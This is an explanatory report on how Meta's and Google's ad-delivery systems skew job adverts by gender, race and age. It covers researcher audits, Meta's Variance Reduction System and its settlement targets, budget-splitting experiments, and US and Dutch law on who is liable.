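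To measure the racial makeup of audiences, Sapiezynski and colleagues built audiences from lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina. They then used Facebook's audience estimates to work out how many people in each audience were on each of two much larger lists, one of Black voters and one of white voters.

| Voters on the original list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included | Ratio for the listed group |
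|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black | Special Ad Audience | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
| White | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% | 2.5 |
| White | Special Ad Audience | 10.4% | 35.8% | 3.4 |

On these figures, the Special Ad Audiences were more skewed by race than the tool they replaced. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists for each race, the new tool was slightly less skewed, so the table may overstate its skew. Most people in these audiences were not on the voter lists, and Sapiezynski and colleagues describe the racial results as suggestive, not conclusive.

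The researchers also tested what might happen if a well-meaning employer looked for people similar to its existing staff, using Facebook as the employer. They generated more than 12 million possible Facebook staff email addresses, and the platform matched about 11,000 of these to users. They built one Special Ad Audience from those users and another from 11,000 users matched to random phone numbers. Men made up 88% of the people a general job advert reached in the audience based on Facebook's staff, and 54% in the audience based on random phone numbers.

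Sapiezynski and colleagues ran more job adverts to the balanced audience based on random phone numbers, and delivery was still skewed. An advert for supermarket jobs reached 72% women, mostly aged 35 and over, while one for jobs in artificial intelligence reached 66% men, nearly all under 35. The targeting was identical, so the difference arose in delivery, as it had in the eleven-job experiment.

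Special Ad Audiences lasted about three years. In *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, Cormican (2022) announced that Meta was withdrawing the tool, calling it "an early way to address concerns". The 2022 settlement covered its use for housing adverts, and Meta chose to end it for jobs and credit too. Meta stopped advertisers from creating new audiences in August and September, and from 12 October it paused remaining adverts that used them. Employers could not go back to lookalike audiences, the original version of the tool, because Meta does not allow them for job adverts.

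### Where the limits apply now

Meta's restrictions began in the United States in December 2019. Meta extended them to adverts reaching Canada a year later and Europe in December 2021, though its *Discriminatory Practices* refers only to "certain parts of Europe". Employers must declare that they are advertising a job, and Meta uses reviewers and software to look for those that do not. A business can opt out of the limits if it is based outside the United States and does not advertise in the restricted countries. An employer in India that advertises only there could therefore still use options that Meta bars in the United States, unless local law forbids it.

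Under the rules Meta updated in May 2026, an employer covered by the limits can choose interests only from an approved list. It cannot exclude people by interest or exclude places within its chosen area. It can still upload a list of people. Since 2025, employers have had to certify that such lists meet Meta's terms, according to Meta's *Version 22.0*, the notes for an update to its advertising software. Certification makes the employer answerable for the list, but it does not measure how many women or Black people are on it.

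Google restricts location targeting less than Meta does. Google's *Employment in personalized advertising* bars employers in the United States and Canada from targeting by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code. However, it lets them target a circle with a radius as small as 1 km, while Meta's minimum is 15 miles, which covers nearly 600 times the area. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a 1 km circle can pick out one racial group at least as well as a ZIP code can. Google makes an exception for some government employers when a characteristic is a genuine requirement of the job.

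LinkedIn's policy forbids adverts that discriminate by age, gender, race and other characteristics, according to ConductAtlas' *Discrimination Prohibition in Advertising*, a summary of platforms' terms. In 2020, when Venkatadri and Mislove studied it, LinkedIn still offered gender and age as targeting options. Facebook's policies also forbade discriminatory targeting in 2016, when it approved ProPublica's advert, so a written ban offers little protection unless the platform enforces it. *Privacy win*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that LinkedIn has since stopped advertisers from targeting people by sensitive personal data, after a complaint that EDRi helped to bring under the European Union's Digital Services Act. In EU law, sensitive data includes race, religion and sexual orientation, but not age or gender.

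Platforms are also taking over choices that employers used to make. Meta's Advantage+ audience tool looks for people likely to respond and treats many of the advertiser's choices as suggestions. The May 2026 rules appear to leave this tool available for job adverts, along with features that extend an audience beyond the interests or list an employer has chosen. A wider eligible audience makes it harder for the employer to exclude a group through targeting, but leaves more of the selection to the predictions that sent the supermarket advert mostly to women.

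### When an employer wants to correct the balance

The ban on targeting by gender also stops employers from using such targeting to reach more women. Lambrecht and Tucker's careers advert reached mostly men. They suggest that the obvious response was to run separate campaigns for men and women, and to spend whatever it took to reach equal numbers. When they tried this, Facebook's system automatically refused the adverts because US law does not allow an employer to aim a job advert at one gender. This was before the 2019 settlement, when other employers were still managing to run job adverts that excluded women.

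The toy auction from the section on prices, where rivals bid more for women than for men, shows what an employer loses.

| Employer's approach | Men reached | Women reached | Total cost | Cost per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bid of 2.5 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 1.67 |
| One bid of 4.5 | 300 | 300 | 1,500 | 2.50 |
| Bids of 2.5 for men and 3.5 for women | 200 | 200 | 800 | 2.00 |

The employer can reach a balanced audience for 800 with separate bids but needs 1,500 with a single bid. An employer limited to a single bid therefore cannot balance its audience on a budget of 800. Meta also bars job adverts from using bid multipliers, which let an advertiser bid more for some people than for others.

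Lambrecht and Tucker point out that shops can still target women, but employers cannot do the same in response. They suggest that platforms offer an option to distribute an advert equally between groups. Employers could then request a balanced audience but not an all-male one.

### Balanced by gender and by race, but not by both

An option of that kind would need to specify which groups to balance. Consider an advert seen by 100 people:

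| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Black | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The audience is half women and half Black, so it passes separate checks on gender and race. But only 20% of the women in it are Black, compared with 80% of the men. If the eligible audience contained 250 people from each of the four groups, the advert would have reached 4% of the Black women and 12% of everyone else. The representation ratio is 1 for women and for Black people overall, but 0.33 for Black women, far below the 0.8 threshold. An employer could produce this result by running one advert that reaches mostly white women and another that reaches mostly Black men, and counting the two audiences together.

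Audits can measure age and gender together because Facebook reports them together. In the test based on Facebook's own staff, men made up 88% of the audience, about 1.6 times their share of the comparison audience. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, more than three times their 15% share of the comparison audience. Looking at gender alone would have hidden most of the younger men's advantage.

Race and gender are harder to measure together, because auditors have to infer race from location. Ali and colleagues reported each separately in the eleven-job experiment, so the share of any combined group can only be estimated as a range. The lumber audience was about 90% men and 72% white, so Black women could have made up anywhere from 0% to 10% of it. The janitor audience was more than 65% women and more than 75% Black, so at least 40% of it was Black women. An auditor could get exact shares by extending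 the voter-list method, listing Black women, white women, Black men and white men in separate regions and rotating the groups through every region.

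## Can a platform even out delivery, and what does it cost?

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) is the largest attempt to even out delivery. Meta built it for housing adverts to settle a US government lawsuit, then chose to extend it to job adverts.

### The 2022 settlement

The case began in August 2018, when the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint about Facebook's targeting options for housing adverts and the way it delivered them. The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing.

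Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to build a system to reduce differences in sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing advert and the people who actually saw it. It also had to withdraw Special Ad Audiences for housing, give the government 30 days to object to any new targeting option for housing adverts, and pay an independent reviewer to check the results every four months. The civil penalty was $115,054, the most the law allowed, according to the Department's web page about the case.

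The agreement was due to lapse at the end of 2022 unless the two sides settled on numerical targets. Damian Williams, the US attorney who brought the case, warned in a U.S. Department of Justice press release that "this office will proceed with the litigation" if Meta did not change its system enough. The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023, which extended the agreement to four years.

The settlement did not cover job adverts. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced that Meta had extended the VRS to US job and credit adverts in October 2023 and would soon cover housing and job adverts in Canada. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had brought several cases against Meta, told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will", not feasibility. Because Meta extended the VRS voluntarily, it did not have to meet targets for job adverts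 or let the reviewer check them.

### How the system corrects an advert

Timmaraju and colleagues, who built the VRS at Meta, describe a cycle that repeats while an advert runs:

1. Meta works out the mix of the eligible audience, counting people who see more adverts of any kind more heavily.
2. It counts the advert's impressions by gender and estimated race.
3. It calculates the difference between the two, which it calls the variance.
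4. It raises or lowers the advert's bid in later auctions to reduce the variance, then counts again.

The variance is half the sum of the gaps between each group's eligible share and its actual share:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

Suppose the eligible audience for a job advert is 50% men and 50% women, but men receive 62% of the impressions and women 38%:

variance = ½ × (|0.50 − 0.62| + |0.50 − 0.38|) = ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12

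The variance is 12%, so for an advert with 1,000 impressions, 120 of them would have to go to women instead of men to remove it. Without the factor of one half, the formula would count each of these impressions twice, as one too many for men and one too few for women.

Meta can't take back impressions, so it tries to balance the audience by changing the advert's score in later auctions:

total value = advertiser bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

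The advertiser bid here is the value of one showing. For the warehouse job in the first section, the bid was 2 cents for Daniel and 1 cent for Maria, and the best rival advert scored 1.5 cents for each of them. If the VRS multiplied the employer's bid by 1.6 for Maria, the advert would score 1.6 cents and she would see it. If it multiplied the bid by 0.7 for Daniel, the advert would score 1.4 cents and he would not see it.

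Meta sets the size of these changes from past auctions. The increase would put an advert at the top of about 40% of auctions, and the cut would put it at the bottom of about 85%. The model that chooses between them receives data on whether a group is getting too few impressions but not on the size of the shortfall, so it treats a 1% variance the same as a 12% variance.

The model doesn't receive anyone's gender or race, only a numerical summary of each person's behaviour, which another model learns from clicks on adverts. During training, Meta raised bids in simulated auctions and scored the model on whether each batch of impressions had reduced the variance, so the model could learn which patterns of behaviour go with which groups. The correction depends on the same kind of link between behaviour and identity that can skew delivery.

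Separate models for gender and race vote on each bid. Suppose an advert is reaching too few women and too few Black people. If the models are accurate, both vote to raise the bid for a Black woman, but the vote is tied for a Black man or a white woman. Meta does not raise the bid when there is a tie, and the version of the system that can also lower bids lowers it. The system could therefore show the advert less often to Black men and white women, even though each belongs to a group that the advert is reaching too little.

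Meta tested the VRS on live housing adverts for two weeks. The version that could only raise bids cut the share of adverts with a variance above 10% by 54% for gender and 30% for race. The version that could also lower bids cut it by 76% and 54%. Both did better in simulations, where the second version cut it by 92% and 68%. Timmaraju and colleagues report only these relative cuts, not how many adverts still had a variance above 10% or how the system changed advertisers' costs.

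### Estimating race without labelling individuals

Meta takes gender from people's profiles. It does not ask US users for their race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes using BISG, the method outside auditors also use. When someone sees a housing advert, Meta adds that person's surname and ZIP code to a batch for the advert. Once the batch is large enough, a separate tool estimates how many impressions went to each racial group, adds the result to the advert's running totals and clears the batch. Meta therefore keeps a racial breakdown for each advert without recording individual users' race.

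Meta also adds random noise to each batch's totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's race from a change in the count. This makes race measurements least reliable for adverts with few impressions, because the noise grows more slowly than the number of impressions. After 100 batches, the combined noise is typically about ten times as large as in one batch, but the number of impressions is 100 times as large.

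### What Meta had to achieve

Meta and the Justice Department set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing adverts with a variance no higher than 5% or 10%, so some adverts could exceed those limits. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. For example, among adverts with at least 300 impressions, the target for a race variance of 10% or less rose from 69.7% to 80.1%.

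Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024. Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, as the independent reviewer, and the Justice Department accepted it.

| Highest variance allowed | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
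| Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Even so, about one housing advert in six with at least 300 impressions had a race variance above 10%.

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but this is weak evidence that the figures are right, because both started from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse could not inspect records of individual people or impressions. It instead tested Meta's method on invented data and found that the results were sensitive to the probability at which BISG assigns someone to a racial group. Guidehouse also received no information about advertisers' costs.

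The Justice Department's page lists five reports, covering January 2023 to August 2024, and Guidehouse found that Meta had complied in all five periods. With a review every four months, Guidehouse should have checked another five periods by spring 2026. The page, which the department last updated in January 2025, lists none of them.

### Whether the settlement and the system have ended

The U.S. Department of Justice told the court in January 2023 that the agreement would end on 27 June 2026. The two sides could have asked the judge to change that date, but the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page, last updated in November 2025, shows no filings after January 2023. Unless they obtained a late extension, Meta's legal duty to run the VRS for housing adverts ended in June 2026, as did the agreement's bar on the government bringing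 a new housing case over the same practices.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. Austin's announcement, which Meta last updated in December 2023, gives no end date. In a paper they presented in June 2026, Corpus and Koenecke describe the VRS as operating, but they did not test it. For job adverts, Meta could have weakened the system or switched it off at any time without breaching the settlement.

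### Testing the system from outside

Basileal Imana and three colleagues tested the VRS in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Meta appears to apply the system to any advert that the advertiser declares as housing, so they ran copies of the same advert with and without that declaration. Because real housing adverts must carry it, the researchers used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

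Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions. The audiences were lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The researchers tested each of the six adverts for both race and gender and repeated every test three times, which gave 36 pairs.

The VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% in all 18 race tests to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests (83%) without the VRS, so there was less to correct. The settlement required 84.5% for adverts of this size, so the gender targets may have been fairly easy to meet.

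These results depend on an estimate of the eligible audience's mix, which outsiders cannot see. The researchers used the average mix that the VRS produced, 42% Black and 58% white, as their estimate of its target. If the system consistently missed its real target, this method would not reveal it. They also targeted the two copies of each advert at different lists of voters so that the copies would not compete with each other, so rival bids may have differed slightly. These problems are unlikely to explain a result that was the same in all 18 race tests.

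The researchers then declared the hair advert, which they expected to skew towards Black women, as an employment or credit advert. Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to these two categories.

| How the researchers declared the hair advert | Black share of impressions | Gap from the estimated eligible share |
|---|---|---|
| No special category, so no VRS | 60–65% | 18–23 points |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
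| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |

The housing version of the system removed nearly all the racial skew, while the employment and credit versions removed only about a quarter of it, leaving their variance above 10%. Meta may have set looser limits for these categories, but it has not published any.

This is the most direct evidence on whether the VRS changes who sees job adverts, and it suggests a small effect. However, it comes from three rounds of tests with one hair-product advert, and the reported comparison covers race, not gender. A test with real vacancies declared as employment adverts would be more informative, but it would need undeclared copies of the same adverts for comparison, which an employer cannot legitimately run.

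### Why a more even audience can be smaller

Across the 36 pairs, the VRS reduced the average number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. With the VRS, an employer whose $20 would have reached 1,000 people would reach about 900.

The toy auction from the section on prices helps explain why. Rivals bid 1 to 3 for men and 2 to 4 for women, and 300 men and 300 women are eligible. Suppose the employer has 500 to spend.

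| How the platform bids for the employer | Men reached | Women reached | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 for everyone | 200 | 100 | 500 |
| 2.5 for men, 3.5 for women | 125 | 125 | 500 |
| 1.5 for men, 2.5 for women | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Raising the bid for women helps 25 more of them see the job, but 75 fewer men see it because each woman costs more to reach. Lowering the bid for men also produces an even audience, but no more women see the job, and the employer has 200 left over. Reducing one group's access without improving the other's is called levelling down. The researchers found signs of it in tests of the hair advert, where the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups in four of six comparisons.

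The employer bears the cost because the VRS changes the employer's bid. At a multiplier of 1.6, the employer wins Maria's slot but might have to pay the rival's 1.5 cents for a showing that it values at 1 cent. The researchers suggest that Meta could share the cost by changing how it prices these adverts. In this example, Meta could charge the employer 1 cent and absorb the other half cent. The researchers also suggest requiring the VRS to deliver at least as many impressions as the advert would have had without it.

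### Weaknesses in the targets

The settlement measured impressions, so a platform could meet the targets by repeatedly showing an advert to a few women. The researchers recommend counting the people reached instead.

Coverage also gives a campaign with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million. The researchers tested how much this could matter using 32,867 political adverts that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024. The target for a race variance of 10% or less would let Meta ignore 19% of adverts with more than 1,000 impressions. If it ignored the largest 19% in the sample, 79% of all impressions would go uncorrected, compared with about 19% if it chose the 19% at random.

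The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this. The Guidehouse results are slight evidence against it, because adverts with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits more often than the wider group with at least 300. But 1,000 impressions is a small campaign, so these results provide little evidence about the largest advertisers. The researchers recommend separate targets for different sizes of advert.

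The overall variance can also be low when a small group has a large shortfall. Suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, while the actual audience is 70%, 8%, 13% and 9%. The variance is ½ × (10 + 7 + 2 + 1) = 10%, so the advert meets the looser limit, although Black people receive just over half of their share. Separate limits for gender and race also don't rule out an audience that is balanced on both but includes few Black women, like the one in the previous section.

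Timmaraju and colleagues defend Meta's use of the eligible audience as the benchmark. They argue that Meta's rules already restrict how advertisers choose that audience, and that adverts remain reasonably relevant when the platform follows the advertiser's targeting. This does not answer Rao and Korolova's objection that an employer can still upload a lopsided list.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and his colleagues tried a simpler way to even out delivery. They split $20 equally between four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared them with one $20 campaign using the VRS. In most of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group and cost less per person.

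Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach. Employers also can't normally split their budgets this way, since Meta bars them from targeting job adverts by gender. The researchers point out that Meta could do it for them, as it already estimates race and divides budgets automatically. The employer would still pay any extra cost of reaching an expensive group, but the bill would probably be lower than under the VRS, and the method would be easier to explain.

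Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting with the state agency that advertised support for small businesses on Google. The agency could target by gender because its adverts were not for jobs, but separate campaigns for men and women would have excluded people whose gender Google did not know. Google does not let advertisers target these "unknown" users on their own, so the researchers designed two pairs of campaigns:

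- one campaign for women, and one for men and unknown users
- one campaign for men, and one for women and unknown users

They ran one pair at a time to reduce competition between the campaigns, and varied the days and hours over six weeks in early 2025. Half of the budget went to reaching men and half to reaching women.

| Campaign type | Men's share of impressions when maximising clicks | Men's share when maximising conversions |
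|---|---|---|
| Original, open to everyone | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| One gender plus unknown users | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One gender only | 52.2% | 52.6% |

The shares leave out unknown users. Corpus and Koenecke present the campaigns that included them as a middle ground, with less skew than the original and lower costs than targeting one gender alone. The evidence for lower costs is stronger than the evidence for less skew. In the campaign that maximised clicks, including unknown users reduced men's share by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. At the original campaign's size, that is about 400 more impressions for women, compared with over 4,000 when the campaigns excluded unknown users.

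In the campaign that maximised conversions, the audience was already split almost evenly by gender, and including unknown users brought it closer to half and half. Targeting one gender made it less even. The comparison is also imperfect because the original campaigns ran from April to November 2024 and the new ones in January and February 2025, when different people may have been looking for business advice.

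Users whose gender was unknown could also affect the estimates. Corpus and Koenecke simulated different mixes of men and women among them. The estimates hardly changed if these users were split evenly or in the same proportions as other users. If 58% of them were men, as one marketing company's data on Google's users implied, the whole campaign was more skewed towards men than it had appeared.

Corpus and Koenecke recommend that platforms give advertisers tools to measure skew and explain why it arises. They also want Google to drop the $2 limit on bids per click in its advertising grants for charities, since a fixed limit can exclude groups that cost more to reach. Public agencies should write access to campaign data into their contracts, because in this case the agency's marketing contractor held the data and was slow to share it. Agencies should also consider offline outreach, such as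 working with libraries and faith groups, when online adverts miss their intended audience.

An employer could follow much of this advice, but not the budget split, because Google bars US employers from targeting job adverts by gender.

### Changing the auction, the bids or the predictions

A platform could build a limit on skew into the auction instead of adjusting one advertiser's bid. Celis and colleagues propose auctions that constrain the mix of people each advert reaches. If the warehouse employer's advert had to reach more women, the platform might have to give it Maria's slot for 1 cent and turn down the rival's bid of 1.5 cents. The platform would bear the cost first, through lower revenue, and the rival would reach fewer of the people it wanted.

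Nasr and Tschantz change how the advertiser bids and leave the auction as it is. In their 2019 paper on bidding strategies, discussed earlier, an employer that must keep its audience balanced sometimes overpays to show its advert to a woman so that it can keep bidding to reach men. The employer bears the cost, while the platform may earn more. An employer on Meta could not use this strategy itself, because it would need to know each viewer's gender and bid accordingly. The platform would have to do it for the employer, much as the VRS does.

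A platform could also stop predicting who will respond to job adverts. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* suggests the milder step of letting users switch off these predictions for housing, job and credit adverts while keeping them for other products.

This could be expensive for employers. In the earlier example with perfect predictions, 200 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women would click on a warehouse job, and the employer can pay for 300 people to see it. Showing the advert to the people predicted to click brings 300 clicks, but showing it to 150 men and 150 women at random would bring about 45. Real predictions are much less accurate, so the loss would be smaller. Some jobseekers would lose as well, because the advert would reach fewer of the people who want the job.

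Switching off predictions would not guarantee an even audience either, because women would still be underrepresented wherever rivals bid more for them.

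## Who is legally responsible for unequal delivery?

When an employer pays for a job advert open to everyone and the platform shows it mostly to men, courts could hold the employer, the platform, both or neither responsible. The platform chose who saw the advert, but it is not hiring anyone. No court appears to have decided after a full trial whether a platform broke the law in how it delivered job adverts, so the arguments rest on government charges, early rulings in related cases and decisions by equality bodies.

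### The employer, the platform, both or neither

The argument for holding employers responsible starts from their existing duty not to discriminate. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a separate law protects older workers. In 2019 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces both laws, found that several employers had broken them by using Facebook's settings to hide job adverts from women or older people.

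An employer that leaves its targeting open has excluded nobody, but it can see from Facebook's reports, which break down an advert's audience by gender and age, that nearly all the viewers are men, and keep paying anyway. The Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (Netherlands Institute for Human Rights), warns in its guide *Recruiter of computer?* that employers are responsible if an algorithm discriminates, even by accident. Employers can reply that they do not control the auction, and that the rules against targeting by gender also stop them from paying extra to reach women.

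The platform controls the auction. Meta's main defence is relevance. According to Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, the company says it shows people the adverts most relevant to them and that any differences even out at scale. Evening out across all adverts would not help a woman who wants a driving job but sees nursing vacancies.

Some state laws forbid aiding and abetting an employer's discrimination, which could make both the employer and the platform liable. A court could also find neither liable if it decided that the employer had excluded nobody and that the platform had a good enough reason to follow its predictions.

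### Intent and effect under Title VII

If Meta's model lowered its estimate for Maria because she is a woman, she could claim intentional discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. She would not need to prove that anyone at Meta disliked women. If the model used only her browsing history but gave low estimates to most women, her claim would be disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent.

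In an ordinary disparate-impact case, the worker identifies a practice and shows that it caused the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer proves this, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) would be an obvious alternative to propose, since Meta built it and has published evidence that it reduces skew.

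Title VII also bans job adverts that indicate a preference for one sex. Newspapers once printed separate "Male" and "Female" columns of vacancies, which the EEOC ruled illegal. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi (2022), in *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, argue that delivering an advert almost entirely to men indicates a preference in the same way. But the advert itself looks neutral, and the people who see it cannot tell who was not shown it. In 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., read similar wording in a local law narrowly and held that it did not cover a claim that Meta had steered adverts by race.

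Title VII applies to employers, trade unions and employment agencies, so anyone suing Facebook under it over other companies' adverts usually has to show that Facebook is an employment agency. The law defines this as anyone who regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. In an earlier case, Facebook compared itself to a newspaper that prints classified adverts. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi counter with a 1972 ruling in which a federal court in Mississippi held that a newspaper could count as an employment agency if it took an active part in sorting vacancies by sex. They also argue that Facebook does more than a newspaper because it identifies people looking for work, chooses which of them to approach and sends them to the employer's website. Facebook could respond that it chooses viewers for other adverts, such as those for shoes, in much the same way, and that this does not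 make it a seller of those products.

### The 2019 housing charge

US housing law avoids this problem because its ban on discriminatory adverts is not limited to landlords and their agents. In March 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with breaking the ban by letting advertisers choose audiences by characteristics close to protected ones, such as an interest in "Hispanic culture". The department also alleged that Facebook's delivery system would not show an advert to a diverse audience if it predicted that people with particular characteristics were most likely to respond.

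The second allegation was that Facebook was responsible for its own choice of viewers, even when the advertiser had not asked for a skewed audience. Ben Carson, then the housing secretary, said that using a computer to limit someone's housing choices could be "just as discriminatory as slamming a door in someone's face".

The Justice Department took the case to court in 2022 and added its own tests. In one, it advertised housing in a mostly white town and a mostly Black town to nearby white and Black users with similar incomes. Facebook showed the adverts for the white town disproportionately to white users and those for the Black town disproportionately to Black users. Because Meta settled, no judge decided whether unequal delivery had broken the law.

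### Section 230 and the choice of audience

Even if a law covers platforms, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may protect them. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A platform can argue that a job advert is the employer's information, and that deciding who sees it is part of a publisher's role. In 2019, in *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about algorithms that matched users with other people's posts.

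The counterargument is that unequal delivery is the platform's own conduct. The wording of a truck-driving advert harms nobody, and a complaint about who sees the advert would be the same whatever it said. This argument succeeded at an early stage of the Equal Rights Center's case against Meta in Washington, D.C. The civil rights group alleges that Meta steers for-profit college adverts towards Black users and public college adverts towards white users, the pattern that Imana and colleagues found in their college audit.

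In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams held that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for harm that comes from other people's content. The alleged harm in this case came from Meta's steering. She also rejected the idea that Meta was immune merely because it would have had nothing to steer without the colleges' adverts.

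The same reasoning would fit job adverts, but other courts don't have to follow it. Williams is a trial judge applying local law, and at that stage she had to assume the group's allegations were true. Meta can still dispute them. In 2023, a California appeals court also refused Facebook this protection in *Liapes v. Facebook*, a case about insurance adverts.

### The truck drivers' complaint

In December 2022 Real Women in Trucking, a non-profit group of female drivers, filed a charge against Meta with the EEOC. The charge identifies more than 75 real job adverts that ran between 2020 and 2022, almost all of them open to all genders and everyone aged 18 or over. The lawyers could see who was shown the adverts because Facebook had classified them as being about social issues, elections or politics. Facebook's public ad library gives the age and gender of viewers for such adverts, but not for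 ordinary US job adverts.

| Job advertised | Women's share of audience | Share aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, North Carolina | 5% | 11% |
| Fleet mechanic, Chicago | under 1% | 9% |
| Entry-level firefighter | 14% | 10% |
| Hospitality and food service worker | 83% | 13% |
| Nurse in a prison | 78% | 18% |

By comparison, women made up about 54% of the Facebook users interested in job hunting, and people aged 55 and over about 29%. Older people are under-represented in every row, including rows where most viewers were women.

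These adverts are not a random sample, because few job adverts are classed as political and the lawyers were looking for skew. The right benchmark is also open to dispute. Women are only about 8% of US truck drivers, so Meta could argue that an audience of 5% women is close to the pool of qualified people. That defence is weaker for entry-level jobs like the firefighting job, whose advertiser complained of very few applicants.

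Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi argue that the employers' targeting can't explain the gaps. Women would have made up 41% of the eligible audience even for an employer that targeted people interested in trucks. But until October 2022 employers could also use Special Ad Audiences, which could be heavily skewed towards men, and they could upload their own lists. Meta knows which adverts used these tools, so an investigator with access to its records could quickly settle whether targeting explains the gaps.

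The charge also blames Facebook for some targeting. In September 2022, Facebook showed an advert for engineers at Portland's transport bureau at least 30,000 times. The advert was restricted to people aged 25 to 54, and Facebook had promised in 2019 to block such adverts.

Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022) quotes Meta's reply that fairness in adverts is "an industry-wide challenge" and that it was working on the problem with civil rights groups, academics and regulators. The charge was still pending when AARP (2023), an organisation for older Americans, announced that lawyers from its foundation had joined the case. No outcome appears to have been made public since then.

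Workers must file an EEOC charge before they can sue under the federal employment laws, according to *Real Women in Trucking*, a page by Gupta Wessler, a law firm that filed one. The charge doesn't decide anything by itself, but the EEOC may then sue on the workers' behalf or give them a letter that lets them go to court themselves.

### The federal retreat and the states

The first of those outcomes has become much less likely. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact cases a low priority. That September the EEOC told its offices to close charges that relied on disparate impact and leave the workers to sue on their own.

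Neither step changed Title VII, which has included disparate impact since Congress amended it in 1991. Private plaintiffs still use the theory. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that refers to disparate impact and accuses Meta of using AI to select people for redundancy, which Meta denies. Those employees knew they were losing their jobs, but a woman who never saw a truck-driving advert does not know that she missed it, and cannot easily show that she would have been hired.

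The truck drivers' charge also alleges intentional discrimination, claiming that Facebook uses age and gender directly, so the policy on disparate impact does not necessarily end the charge. But Meta holds the strongest evidence of how Facebook's models use gender. Without an EEOC investigation, the group would probably have to sue and persuade a judge to order Meta to disclose it.

States have filled part of the gap. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, bar employers from using automated systems to discriminate, including software that directs job adverts to targeted groups. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in recruitment in a way that has a discriminatory effect. Both states' rules apply mainly to employers. California's also cover agents who recruit for an employer, but it is unclear whether a platform that only chooses who sees an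 advert counts as an agent.

The Washington, D.C., case offers a more direct way to hold the platform responsible. The Equal Rights Center did not need to show that Meta was an employer or an employment agency, because local law bans discrimination by any "place of public accommodation", which can include an online business. The Center treats personalised adverts as a service that Meta must provide equally. D.C. consumer law also lets a public-interest group sue on behalf of a class of consumers, so the Center does not need to find a specific user who missed a specific advert.

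The group also alleges that Meta misleads people by saying it chooses adverts for their relevance when it chooses them partly by race. This claim does not depend on disparate impact. Brody, who led the legal team that developed the case, urges state attorneys general to use the same approach. He cites a 1950 Supreme Court ruling on segregated railway dining cars to rebut the relevance defence. The railway had pointed to low demand from Black passengers, but the court held that average demand was "no answer to the particular passenger who is denied service". A woman looking for work as a mechanic could likewise object to an estimate based on other women. However, the railway could have given the passenger a seat, while a platform always has to choose a few viewers from a large eligible audience.

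### The Dutch decision

Indirect discrimination in European law is much the same idea as disparate impact. A neutral practice is unlawful if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The complainant only has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then disprove it, which helps complainants when the accused company holds the evidence.

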